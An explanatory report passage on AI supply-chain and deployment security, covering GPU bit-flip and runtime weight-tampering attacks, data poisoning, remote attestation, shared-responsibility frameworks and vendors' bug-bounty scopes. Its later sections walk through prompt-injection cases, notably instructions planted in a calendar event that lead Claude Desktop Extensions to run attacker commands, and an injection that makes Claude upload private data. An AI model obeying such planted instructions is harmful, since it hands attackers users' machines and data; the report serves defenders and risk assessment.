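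They targeted a model's weights. A computer stores each weight as a number with an exponent, so flipping one bit of the exponent can make the weight enormously larger or smaller, and the error spreads through the rest of the calculation. iTnews' *Researchers demo AI-crippling GPUHammer attack* points out that the attack matters most in cloud services, where several customers' data may share a bank of memory. The attack ruins the model's accuracy, which the retailer's scheduled tests would probably catch quickly, though they wouldn't reveal the cause.

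In 2026 two research teams, working separately, went further by flipping bits in the memory of two Nvidia cards and using the errors to gain full control of the host machine, as Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports. The attacks work only if the operator has not turned on the IOMMU, a component that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach. It is off by default in the machine's basic settings. As with Ray, someone has to know about the safe configuration and choose it.

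A more precise attack became public on October 29, 2026, when CNN published *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026). The story covered work by Eclypsium, which sells security for hardware and firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls a device). Eclypsium's own paper is *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*. Nvidia took part in the demonstration, according to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, which Garland (2026) wrote for Eclypsium.

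Eclypsium's researchers remotely changed a model's weights while it was running. According to 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, a Taiwanese news report, one altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking medical care immediately. Such an attack can take less than a minute, and users see no sign of it. Eclypsium used Nvidia equipment but believes the same approach would work on other hardware.

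These demonstrations don't measure how often such an attack would succeed against a well-defended data center. The attacker first needs control of some part of the infrastructure beneath the model. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that the easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. Nvidia responded that the industry already knew of these scenarios and that strong protection of memory access blocks them. That may well be true of machines whose operators have turned the protection on. Nvidia also announced a new security platform, so both companies have a commercial interest in how these attacks are perceived.

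The demonstration exposes a gap in one of the controls against altered model files. A platform provider can check a file's signature as it loads the model, but Eclypsium changed the weights after loading and left the file on disk unchanged. If an attacker made such a change and reversed it an hour later, inspecting the file afterward would reveal nothing. The retailer's tests might catch a change that affected many answers, but only if they ran during that hour.

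A hardware attack can also reveal information without changing anything. NC State's *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data* (2025) describes a processor flaw that compromises the privacy of AI users' data. The researchers distinguish it from attacks that steal something stored in memory, such as the model itself. The platform provider also depends on the chip maker to address chip flaws, and the chip maker may be able to only partly fix hardware it has already sold.

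### The same threats when the retailer runs the model

The retailer could avoid some of these suppliers by downloading an open model and running it on rented cloud machines or its own. The threats would be much the same, but different parties would have to deal with them. The table shows who could make the main repair in each arrangement.

| Layer | Hosted model | Own model on rented machines | Own model on own machines |
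|---|---|---|---|
| Libraries in the assistant | Retailer | Retailer | Retailer |
| Serving software and its network settings | Platform provider | Retailer | Retailer |
| Libraries in the serving software | Platform provider | Retailer | Retailer |
| Isolation from other tenants | Platform provider | Cloud company | No outside tenants |
| Firmware and memory settings | Platform provider | Cloud company | Retailer, with the maker's updates |
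| Design flaws in processors | Chip maker | Chip maker | Chip maker |

Nvidia sells packaged models that customers run themselves. It promotes this arrangement as having "no external dependencies" and says sensitive data never leaves the customer's infrastructure. Keeping the data in-house is a real advantage. If Notion had run its own models for the same work, there would have been no transcripts at Fireworks to steal. The claim about dependencies is harder to accept, because the customer would still rely on Nvidia for the processors, the drivers and the container the model comes in.

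Self-hosting also makes the retailer responsible for securing its own server, which many owners of Ray clusters failed to do. A cloud company has staff who close ports and install patches on thousands of machines, while the retailer has only a few developers, who would rather improve the assistant. It might end up with a server that nobody has maintained since the person who installed it left. The retailer could check its third assumption directly, but it would benefit little unless it assigned somebody to do so.

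For a small team, a hosted model probably carries less risk from exposed serving software and unpatched libraries. Self-hosting makes more sense when the main worry is that a supplier will keep sensitive data, or when the company already runs servers well. Renting machines is a compromise that leaves the cloud company responsible for tenant isolation and firmware.

### Asking a machine to prove what it runs

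Remote attestation offers a way to check a machine that somebody else controls. It is a cryptographic proof of what software the machine is running. It usually works together with a trusted execution environment, a protected area in which the processor keeps data that even the operating system and the cloud company's administrators can't read. In outline, the check has four steps:

1. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each processor and publishes what others need to verify its signatures.
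2. When the protected software starts, the processor records hashes of it.
3. The retailer's program sends a random number. The processor signs that number, the hashes and a public encryption key whose private half stays in the protected area.
4. The retailer's program verifies the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved versions. If everything matches, it encrypts the prompt with that key and sends it.

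The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old answer. The encryption key ties the proof to the conversation, so only the software the retailer has just checked can read the prompt. An administrator at the cloud company could still shut the machine down, but would see only encrypted data.

Model providers have their own reasons to want this. A paper on confidential inference by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs treats protecting customers' data and protecting the model as separate aims. Which is more pressing can depend on who owns the machine. Customers want proof before they send prompts to a model in the provider's cloud, while a provider that ships its model to a customer's own servers wants proof before it releases the key that decrypts the weights.

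The second situation is common for hospitals and other organisations that keep sensitive records on their own premises. NVIDIA recommends trusted execution environments there because they remove the need to trust the host machine. But an organisation that owns the machine can open it, attach instruments to it and take as long as it likes. If it extracted the processor's signing key, it could forge the proof. A provider that ships its weights to customers therefore relies on the chip's resistance to physical attack as well as on the cryptography.

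Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. A Ray cluster with an open Jobs API could pass the check, because the hashes would match a genuine version of Ray. A poisoned model would pass too, just as it would pass a signature check. The hashes also record the software only when it is measured, so they may not reveal changes an attacker makes later by exploiting a flaw in it. The protected memory should block the kind of tampering from the host machine that Eclypsium demonstrated, but only if it covers the GPU as well as the main processor.

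The comparison in the last step also requires somebody to maintain the list of approved hashes, which changes with every update, and to decide whether each new version deserves approval. If the retailer accepts whatever list the platform provider publishes, it has proof that the machine runs the software the provider intended. That rules out a rogue administrator or an intruder having replaced the software, but not a bad decision by the provider.

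Data outside the protected area gets no benefit. The Notion transcripts were in a dataset at Fireworks, and a proof about the machine that answers requests would not have covered that copy. Some hosts promise "zero data retention", meaning they don't keep prompts or replies. Nanos and colleagues report that a number of providers were not honoring this promise, and that OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, delisted 125 endpoints that had advertised it. Attestation could let a customer verify such a promise, but only if the provider publishes the serving code, someone competent reads it, and the prompts never pass unencrypted through any other machine.

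## How shared-responsibility models assign these risks

The retailer's three assumptions hold only if somebody does the work to maintain them. For anything that runs in the cloud, people usually look up who does that work in a shared-responsibility model, a published division of security tasks between providers and their customers. Cloud companies wrote the first such models, and several organisations have since adapted the idea to AI.

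### The cloud rule

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, distinguishes security *of* the cloud from security *in* the cloud. As TechTarget's *Shared responsibility model* explains, AWS is responsible for the first, which covers the computers, storage and networks, and customers are responsible for the second, which includes their own data. According to SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), early customers often believed that a vendor who held their data was also responsible for safeguarding it.

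The division of responsibility depends on the type of service. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* explains that an organisation running everything on its own premises is responsible for all of it, and that the provider takes on more at each step from infrastructure to platform to software as a service. Trent (2026), in *The Shared Responsibility Model Is a Shared Blame Model*, points out that the customer almost always remains responsible for its data and for deciding who gets access. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) acknowledges gray zones between the provider's responsibilities and the customer's, and TechTarget adds that no standard model exists because duties differ from provider to provider.

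The rule makes it easy to assign responsibility for two of the retailer's assumptions. The key controls access, so the retailer has to protect it, as Google told the Mexican startup with the $82,314 bill. The platform provider has to protect the host. The risk of a poisoned model is harder to assign. The retailer didn't put the model in the cloud, and the model isn't a building, a machine or a network. It could count as part of the service the cloud company sells, but that company may have received it already poisoned from a third party, and the rule divides responsibility only between the cloud company and its customer.

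### Microsoft's three layers

Microsoft's shared-responsibility model for AI divides an application into three layers. The platform layer runs the model and offers it through an API. The application layer is the product people use, along with its connected data sources and plugins. The usage layer covers how people use the product, including their accounts, the company's policies and staff training. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security, though a provider may leave some security duties to the customer as settings to configure.

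The retailer buys a platform service, so the provider would build and protect the platform, including a filter for harmful inputs and outputs. The retailer would build the application and a second safety system that inspects what goes into the prompt and what passes between the model and its tools. The retailer would also be responsible for how the application is used.

Microsoft advises customers to start with finished products such as its Copilot assistants, to move to a platform service only if those don't meet their needs, and to build custom models only if they have deep expertise. Microsoft sells the finished products, but the advice is sound for a company with few security staff because it leaves the customer fewer tasks to neglect. Using a finished product doesn't reduce the risk of a poisoned model, however, and it gives the customer even less opportunity to examine the model.

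The principle that duties follow tasks sensibly makes whoever trains the model responsible for preventing poisoning. The layers obscure this because they put training data and hosting together in the platform layer. That grouping is accurate for a company that trains and hosts its own models, but it is less helpful for Azure OpenAI, where one company trained the model and another runs it.

### Five roles and 247 controls

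The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, separates those two companies. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) lists 243 control objectives in 18 domains and defines five roles:

- The model provider trains and distributes models.
- The orchestrated service provider runs the platform that makes models available to businesses.
- The application provider builds products on top of models.
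- The AI customer uses those products or services.
- The cloud service provider supplies the infrastructure underneath.

The retailer's cloud company fills two of these roles, and the retailer fills two others. Separating the platform from the infrastructure is useful when different companies supply them, as with Fireworks AI and the cloud company that hosted its research machines.

*Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025) explains that the matrix classifies every control in five ways, including by ownership, and that data poisoning is one of its nine threat categories. The total had risen to 247 controls by late June 2026, when Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026) described version 1.1. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, counts 13 controls in the model security domain, which covers threats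 such as model poisoning and unauthorized access to models. The package also includes a supplier assessment questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ.

The matrix covers data poisoning and has a place to record owners, but the accompanying guidance divides the work less clearly. For the control on preventing and detecting data poisoning, the guidance lists measures for "All Actors", including vetting data sources, tracking where data came from, checking digital signatures and auditing datasets. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) repeats this list without additions in the part specific to model providers, even though only they can vet the data used in pretraining. A retailer couldn't follow the general list literally, because it would have to audit datasets it can't see.

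The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) is more realistic about the customer's role. It says the customer should watch the model's output for illogical results, compare it periodically with what the business expects, and report anything odd to the model provider. The retailer can do all of this, though these checks would rarely catch a backdoor with a hidden trigger. It may help more to follow the guidelines' suggestion that a customer include its dependence on a model with training data "of questionable provenance" in the company's overall risk management. Such an entry needs an owner, who would then have to decide whether to accept the risk.

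Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementing CCM Supply Chain Management Controls*, which concerns the older matrix for cloud services, describes a shared control as one where both parties define, document and manage their duties together. It advises providers to state their own duties clearly and "not leave the customer to guess". The poisoning guidance leaves some duties unclear, so a customer should read it alongside the ownership entries in the matrix.

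### The coalition's five layers

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)'s *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) is the most direct attempt to name an owner for each part of an AI system. CoSAI approved it on May 26, 2026. The announcement lists Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM among the contributors (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026), so companies that provide models and platforms helped decide what such providers should be responsible for.

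The framework keeps Microsoft's application and platform layers and arranges the rest differently. The top layer, business and usage, covers regulation, policies and decisions about how to use AI. The information layer below it covers data and access to that data. The application and platform layers come next, followed by a separate layer for the model provider at the bottom.

The framework also defines eight personas, or types of party. Four roughly match the parties in the retailer's case: the model provider, the platform provider, the application developer, and the people in charge of governance at the deploying organisation. The other four are users, data suppliers, the party that serves the model (runs it and returns its answers), and the agentic provider, which supplies the software that lets a model plan and carry out actions. One company can be several personas.

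The central principle is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party, though another party may be responsible for doing the work. Chuvala (2026), in *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, takes this to mean that "shared" can never be the final answer to who is accountable.

The framework's main matrix sets the five layers against four types of service. Each cell has an entry for the customer and one for the provider. These are the customer's entries:

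| Layer | Finished AI application | AI platform | Agent platform | Rented infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Shared | Customer-owned | Customer-owned | Customer-owned |
| Information | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Application | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Platform | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Model provider | Not applicable | Model evaluation | Shared | Customer-owned |

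The retailer is in the second column. It owns its business decisions, evaluates the model before choosing it, and shares responsibility with the provider for the three layers in between. An appendix divides those layers further. The retailer designs the application and its safety systems and manages its own data, while the provider supplies development tools, encryption, computing power and what the appendix describes as basic guardrails.

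### Who answers for each part of the prompt

The framework applies the same idea to the text that reaches the model. An AI platform's customer is accountable for both the user's question and the standing instructions, so the retailer is accountable for whatever its shoppers type. Only the retailer can check that text before it goes any further.

The agentic provider is accountable for the prompts a model uses to plan its steps and call tools. The retailer also takes this role, because its own developers wrote the refund function and the code around it. If it had bought a finished assistant from a software firm, that firm would be accountable for the standing instructions, the retrieved documents and the tool prompts. The model provider is accountable for the model's built-in safety prompts under every type of service.

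The remaining row, retrieved documents, is marked "Shared" for an AI platform. An attacker could poison these product documents with a handful of planted texts. The retailer decides what enters the collection, while the platform provider may supply the search tool. By the framework's own principle, this row should be split in two, one for the contents and one for the search.

### From L0 to L5

Accountability also shifts as an AI agent acts more independently. The framework adapts its six autonomy levels, L0 to L5, from a standard for self-driving vehicles.

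| Level | What the human does | Who is accountable for the agent's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| L0, no automation | Carries out every action, using the AI only for information | End user or organisation |
| L1, human-initiated | Starts each action | End user or organisation |
| L2, human-approved | Approves a plan before the agent carries it out | Application developer |
| L3, human-supervised | Watches while the agent works within limits | Application developer |
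| L4, human on the loop | Handles exceptions only | Application developer and agentic provider |
| L5, full autonomy | Reviews what happened afterwards | Application developer and agentic provider |

The reasoning seems to be that whoever can stop a bad action should be accountable for it. A person who starts every step can choose not to take the next one. Once the agent acts on its own, its behavior depends mostly on limits that somebody programmed in advance. The organisation is always accountable for deciding what those limits are and when a human must step in.

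The retailer's assistant spans several levels. It is at L0 when it answers a question about a parcel. Refunds above the $5,000 total need human approval, which puts them at L2. Smaller refunds need no approval, so they are at L3 if an employee is watching and L4 if staff look only at the exceptions. It would make sense for the retailer to classify each function separately, since a single label for the whole assistant would hide the riskiest part.

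Suppose the retailer drops the approval rule to save staff time, which moves large refunds from L2 to L4. The developers were already accountable for the agent's behavior. At L4 an agentic provider in theory shares that accountability, but the retailer has no such provider. A company that bought its agent software might assume that the supplier had taken on part of the risk, but the supplier may not know that the customer changed the setting. The framework recommends putting such accountability in the contract at L5, which would be sensible at L4 too.

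### The three threats under the framework

The framework clearly assigns the risk of poisoned pretraining data to model providers. They must verify the sources and licensing of their training data, keep a record of each dataset from its raw form to the final model, sign their models and disclose vulnerabilities. This improves on the cloud rule, which did not include model providers.

However, these duties concern where data came from more than whether it is harmful. A provider could know which web page every document came from and still train on 250 poisoned documents. The framework mentions data poisoning by name only in a sample prompt, which readers can give to a language model along with the framework to work out who owns the risk, who controls it and who has authority to accept it. These are the right questions, but the framework leaves readers to answer them.

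The risk of tampering after release belongs instead to whoever serves the model, which in the retailer's case is the platform provider. That party should check the model's integrity when loading it and while it runs. The runtime check matters because a signature check at loading would not have caught Eclypsium's attack.

A stolen key falls under the identity and access management component, for which the organisation is accountable and the platform provider is responsible. The application developer has only a supporting role. This is reasonable between companies, since the retailer chooses who may use its account and the provider builds the controls that enforce that choice. It is a little misleading within the retailer, where the developers decide where the key is stored, so the business should explicitly assign that work to them.

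The framework is less useful once somebody has stolen the key. Its tables have no row for spending caps or for the charges a thief runs up. In the illustrative theft of the retailer's key, an immediate cap limited the loss more than any other measure, and only the provider can build one. A retailer that relied on the framework alone might never ask the provider about one.

For an attack on the host, the platform provider is accountable for the computing infrastructure, and must also keep intruders out and notify customers of incidents. The retailer has a supporting role as application developer and no role as deploying organisation. Chip makers aren't among the eight personas, so the platform provider is also accountable for flaws in processors that it bought and can't repair. This may still be the best arrangement for the retailer, because it has one party to ask instead of a list of component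 makers.

### How self-hosting changes the answers

If the retailer downloads an open model and runs it on rented machines, the last column of the matrix applies, and the retailer is responsible for every layer. The table shows who is accountable for each threat in both arrangements.

| Threat | Hosted model | Downloaded model on rented machines |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pretraining data | Model provider | Unclear |
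| Model files altered after release | Platform provider | Retailer |
| Stolen API credential | Retailer | Retailer |
| Attack on the serving software | Platform provider | Retailer |
| Attack on the rented machines themselves | Platform provider | Cloud company |

Most of this follows from the retailer's own staff now having to load the model and run the serving software. An open port on a Ray cluster, for example, would be their mistake. The credential row stays the same, but a thief might steal the retailer's cloud login instead of a key to a hosted model, and use that login to rent expensive machines.

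The first row is unclear because the framework contradicts itself. One appendix assigns the governance of training data to the model provider. Another gives customers who rent infrastructure "full accountability for training data governance and model behavior", and lists open models such as Llama among the usual cases. Full accountability is fair for a company that trained its own model, but a company that downloaded Llama can't govern data that Meta collected. It can choose another model, test this one and scan the weights for backdoors, and its accountability should probably be limited to those steps.

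There is a similar conflict over guardrails. A customer who rents infrastructure must implement all of them, yet the table of prompts assigns built-in safety prompts to the model provider. Separating what the provider trained into the weights from what the customer adds around the model might reconcile the two, except that a built-in prompt is only text, which anyone running the model on their own machine can delete. If the retailer deletes it, the model provider can hardly be held responsible for its absence.

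Responsibility for fine-tuning is also hard to assign, even with a hosted model. The component table makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning and the application developer responsible for it, while the appendix on AI platforms assigns training data management to the customer. If the retailer fine-tuned a model on its support conversations, only the retailer could know which customers wrote them, so it should treat that data as its own risk under either table.

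### One accountable party per component

Eleven of the customer's twenty entries in the main matrix are "Shared". The Coalition for Secure AI reasonably reconciles these entries with the framework's central principle by explaining that a layer contains many components, and that "Shared" means each side has its own defined duties within the layer. The component tables support this explanation, since each of their 17 rows has exactly one party marked as accountable.

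The principle breaks down in a few places where a single component has to be divided, such as the retrieved documents. It also breaks down for the behavior of an agent at L4 or L5, because the agentic provider "assumes shared accountability" for it with the application developer. If such an agent signs a bad contract, the provider and the developer can each blame the other, which the framework was meant to prevent.

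Every provider entry in the main matrix reads "Provider-managed", including those for rented infrastructure. The legend defines this as the provider owning and operating the layer. It defines "Customer-owned" as the customer being fully accountable, with no default controls from the provider, so the same layer can't be both. The matrix is probably meant to show the division given in the appendix, where the cloud company manages the machines, storage and networks and keeps tenants apart, and the customer manages everything above. A reader who skips the appendix might conclude that the cloud company manages the retailer's application.

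In the framework's worked example, an attacker uses prompt injection to get past a chatbot's guardrails and obtain personal data. Four parties are accountable. As with the layers, each answers for a different component, although the overlap seems to conflict with the principle. The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting its weaknesses. The platform provider answers for isolating tenants, which limits the damage. The application developer answers for guardrails, input checks and access to the data, and the deploying organisation answers for classifying the data and responding to the incident. The framework is meant to get people to ask which controls failed and who must repair them, instead of whose fault the incident was.

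That is a good way to organise repairs, but it works less well for assigning the loss, because the person whose data leaked has suffered one loss, not four. Suppose the model resists 90% of injection attempts, the application's filter stops 90% of the rest, and the access check stops 99% of what remains. One attempt in 10,000 succeeds, so an attacker who makes 50,000 attempts gets through about five times. Everyone may have delivered what they promised, and no owner has a fault to fix. The remaining risk has no assigned owner in the example.

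The governance persona at the deploying organisation comes closest to owning the remaining risks. It sets acceptable levels of risk and keeps a register of risks with a named owner for each. On this reading, the framework makes the retailer responsible for every risk that the other parties' controls don't catch. This is probably right as a default, since the retailer chose to put the assistant in front of customers, but the framework would be clearer if it stated this.

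### What the three-layer models say about training data

The coalition justifies its extra layers by comparing them with existing three-layer models, including Microsoft's shared-responsibility model for AI, and marks the governance of training data as "Not addressed" in the older models. But Microsoft says the platform layer requires protecting "the infrastructure that runs the AI model, training data, and specific configurations". The wording is ambiguous, but infrastructure doesn't run training data, so Microsoft most likely means that the data needs protection too.

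"Not addressed" is therefore too strong, though the coalition is right that Microsoft gives the subject only a couple of words. Safeguarding data also isn't the same as governing it. Securing a stored dataset protects it from intruders but doesn't remove a document that was already poisoned when the provider collected it. The more important difference is that the new framework separates the model provider from the platform provider, so readers can tell which of the two companies to ask.

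### No consequences for failure

The framework sets no consequences for a party that fails in its duties. It leaves enforcement, liability and remedies to regulation, contracts and company policy, and advises organisations to deal with them in their agreements with suppliers.

This is understandable because an industry group can't impose penalties, but it limits what the retailer can conclude from the tables. A cell that lists the model provider as accountable for training data gives the coalition's opinion about who should be. According to the announcement, the document doesn't necessarily represent the views of all the coalition's members, so a provider hasn't accepted that responsibility just by joining. A risk has no owner until some party agrees to take it on, and the framework only proposes who should.

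According to the framework, AWS had no published responsibility model for AI at the time. In June 2026, Chuvala wrote that mappings to individual providers were on the coalition's roadmap, and set out to write one for Anthropic because nobody else had written one.

Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026) raises a related objection, that defining who is responsible is necessary but not enough without proof that they did the work. Cloud providers solved this with standard SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor describes a provider's controls. The framework does list the evidence each party should produce, including SOC 2 reports for platform providers. For model providers, it mostly lists documents they write themselves, such as model cards, so the retailer gets the weakest proof from the providers whose work it can see least.

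### Shared responsibility or shared blame

In November 2026, Trent criticized these models for mainly giving each side an explanation after something has gone wrong. Trent writes about cloud services in general and accepts that providers can't know every customer's data and business, but argues that they also design the settings customers have to get right. These settings are numerous and keep changing, and the defaults often favor quick adoption over security.

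The main example is a breach at Capital One, a US bank. A misconfigured firewall and an access role with too many permissions let an intruder read sensitive data the bank stored with AWS. The intruder never compromised AWS's own infrastructure, so under the shared-responsibility model the failure was mostly Capital One's. Critics, including at least one US senator, asked whether AWS should have made such mistakes harder to commit. Customers still bear the consequences of such breaches, although Trent observes that they can truthfully reply that ordinary work led to the insecure configuration, just as providers can truthfully reply that their service behaved as configured.

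Several cases in AI fit this description, including Ray's authentication, which was at first off by default, and Azure's default use of keys. In the clearest case, Google Maps keys began to work for Gemini without warning to their owners. Under the coalition's table, the customer would be accountable for identity and access here too, although it could not have known there was anything to manage.

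SiliconANGLE's analysts raised a different objection in September 2026. They argue that cloud computing divided responsibility by layer, while AI agents spread authority along a chain of models, platforms, partners and customers. An agent may take thousands of steps before a person gets involved. The analysts want a model of shared accountability that settles what each party may do, who can halt an agent, who can show afterwards what it did, and "who pays when it goes wrong". The coalition's framework partly addresses the first three through its autonomy levels, its requirement that humans can always intervene, and its evidence lists, but it leaves the fourth to contracts.

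Defenders answer that vague duties are worse. BSA (2025), a trade group for software companies, argues that blurring the roles of developers and deployers can burden one party unfairly or let another escape accountability, while clear obligations let each manage its own risks. As a practical example, the coalition's announcement describes a car dealership whose chatbot agreed to sell a new Chevrolet for one dollar. Nobody had decided who should set limits on what the chatbot could promise, a gap within one company that a simple table of duties might well have closed.

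Trent also gives the arguments for the current division. Strict defaults can break legitimate work, and unlimited liability for customers' mistakes would raise prices and slow new features. Customers who ignore their own duties will have breaches whatever the provider does. These are good reasons not to make providers responsible for everything, but they don't show that the current division is right. The coalition claims that clear accountability "eliminates finger-pointing during incidents", but it doesn't describe any organisation that has used the framework during an incident.

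The two sides disagree more about who should be responsible for a customer's initial settings than about how to divide the work. Google already argues, under the name "shared fate", that the traditional division doesn't go far enough and that customers need secure settings by default. A framework could reflect this by treating default settings as a separate component and making the provider accountable for them and for any later change to what they allow. The retailer would then be responsible for a key it had opened to the whole internet, but the provider would be responsible if the key already worked from anywhere when it was issued.

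## Vulnerabilities that vendors place outside their own threat models

Shared-responsibility models divide duties in advance and in general terms. When a researcher reports a specific flaw in an AI product, the vendor has to decide whether to fix it. Sometimes a vendor agrees that an attack works but concludes that its customers should deal with it.

### From a report to a verdict

Many vendors accept reports from outsiders through a bug bounty or an unpaid vulnerability disclosure program, which offers researchers some legal protection. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 40% of 264 AI vendors ran a bounty program and 16% an unpaid one, while 36% had no public channel for reports. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

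The vendor, or a platform such as HackerOne that handles reports for it, first checks whether the report is in scope, meaning that the program accepts that product and that kind of flaw. Somebody then tries to reproduce the attack, and the vendor rates its severity, often on the 0-to-10 Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

Microsoft rates the severity of AI vulnerabilities on a separate scale. A prompt injection is critical if the attacker can take another user's data, or act on that user's behalf, without the user clicking anything, and important if the user has to click. If the attack only changes what the model writes, Microsoft calls it a content-related issue and assesses it separately. Poisoning is critical when the model makes decisions about other people or writes text for them. Getting a model to reveal its standing instructions is out of scope, so the retailer shouldn't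 put secrets in its model's instructions.

The vendor can then fix the flaw, call it intended behavior or declare it out of scope. "Intended behavior" means the product works as designed, and Ray's makers took this position on the Jobs API. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, which needs a fix, from an "abuse risk", which is often inherent in a feature that people want. The vendor therefore keeps the feature and adds protections around it.

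"Out of scope" means only that the program won't handle or pay for the report. The vendor may still fix the flaw or describe the risk in its documentation. Anthropic offers a discretionary $100 for reports that lead it to document a risk. The customer is then expected to manage that risk, which requires someone there to read the documentation.

### What four vendors accept

Vendors' scope rules tend to cover harmful actions but not bad answers. Piao and colleagues found that policies seldom included hallucinations (17%) or jailbreaks (27%), in which a user gets a model to break its own rules. They included prompt injection more often (71%).

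The table compares the published positions of four large vendors. Several of these positions concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that provides one of these connections.

| Vendor | Prompt injection | Third-party tools | Actions the user approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Jailbreaks and harmful answers are out of scope. Getting past the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, is a vulnerability | Anthropic doesn't manage or audit MCP servers | Users who let Claude Code edit files without asking are responsible if other software then runs those files |
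| OpenAI | In scope if it hijacks a victim's agent and works at least half the time | Researchers must follow the third party's terms when testing MCP risks | No separate rule in the announcement |
| Google | Out of scope if it affects only content, in scope if it changes a victim's account or leaks data | Depends on the product | The rule on leaks covers those without the user's approval |
| Microsoft | Rated by its effect | No separate rule in the severity table | An attack that needs the user's clicks is less severe |

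Anthropic's positions come from its bounty rules of May 7, 2026, except for the statement about MCP servers, which comes from the Claude Code documentation. That documentation advises customers to write their own servers or use ones from providers they trust, so a retailer that connects an MCP server from a provider it doesn't know can't assume that Anthropic has checked it.

OpenAI (2026) set its 50% threshold in March for a new program on safety and abuse. The threshold gives staff something they can reproduce, which matters because models don't respond the same way every time. It works less well as a measure of risk, because an attacker who emails the same hidden instruction to 10,000 people whose agents read their mail would have 1,000 victims at a 10% success rate. OpenAI also considers other flaws case by case if they have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which favors problems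 that an engineer can fix over general weaknesses of models.

SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google argued a reward program is the wrong format for content problems and directed people to the reporting tools inside its products. Google still considers prompt injection important. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) called indirect prompt injection, where the instructions arrive in a web page or other outside content, the primary new threat to browsers that act for their users.

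Vendors may decline to pay for reports of an attack even when its effects are harmful. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, notes that Google listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as "known issues" in Antigravity, its coding tool. Google was working on them but wouldn't pay for further reports. A vendor that calls a flaw a "known issue" acknowledges a problem, unlike one that calls it "intended behavior," but neither response protects customers in the meantime.

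### Claude Desktop Extensions

On February 9, 2026, LayerX, a browser security vendor, disclosed a flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions. The extensions are MCP servers that Anthropic packages for one-click installation and distributes through its marketplace. They let Claude use services such as Google Calendar, and some let it run commands on the user's computer.

LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes an attacker who puts instructions in a calendar event. When the user later asks Claude, in vague terms, to check the calendar and deal with it, Claude treats the instructions as part of the request and passes them to an extension that can run programs. This gives the attacker control of the computer. Claude's desktop extensions run with the user's full privileges, whereas browser extensions run in a sandbox, a closed-off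 environment that limits the damage they can do.

LayerX counted more than 10,000 active users and 50 affected extensions, and gave the flaw the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. The attack requires a source of outside text and a tool that can run commands, and LayerX's total doesn't show how many people had installed both. The score is also debatable, because under CVSS version 3 an attack can score 10.0 only if it needs no action from the user. If the user's request to Claude counts as an action, the score falls to about 9.6, which is still critical.

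Anthropic declined to fix a zero-click flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, replying that it "falls outside our current threat model". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, Anthropic described the MCP integration as a local development tool that works within the user's environment. It said that users choose which servers to run, and that the servers can reach only what the users' permissions allow. A spokesperson added that a victim would have had to install these tools intentionally and let them run without prompts, and compared this to installing any third-party software.

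Another reason, which The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth* attributes to the researchers, is that a fix would make Claude less useful by restricting how freely it combines tools.

LayerX and Anthropic agree that no confirmation appeared before the command ran. LayerX emphasized this point, while Anthropic said it happened because the user had allowed the tool to run without confirmation. They disagree about how much the user had agreed to. Someone who lets Claude run commands without asking has probably agreed to commands that follow from their own requests, but is much less likely to have meant to accept commands from anybody who can send them a calendar invitation.

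Anthropic's bounty rules from three months later don't mention Desktop Extensions. They do describe a project to fix bypasses of Claude Code's permission prompt, so Anthropic accepts responsibility when that prompt fails, but not for everything that happens after a user turns it off. According to Anthropic's newer documentation, Claude Code asks users to confirm that they trust a new MCP server, except when it runs non-interactively. That check would help against a malicious server, but it wouldn't stop the attack LayerX described, in which every server worked as its maker intended and the harm came from the calendar.

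Anthropic has also changed its position on a related kind of flaw. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* reports that a researcher used prompt injection to make Claude upload a user's private data to the researcher's account, and that Anthropic now treats such flaws as reportable.

### The Cursor flaw

Cursor is an AI code editor. On December 15, 2025, Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, reported that Cursor for Windows could run a malicious program hidden in a project as soon as a developer opened the project's folder. The attack did not involve a language model. The program ran with the developer's access, which could include cloud credentials. An attacker could therefore also have used this flaw to steal the retailer's API key.

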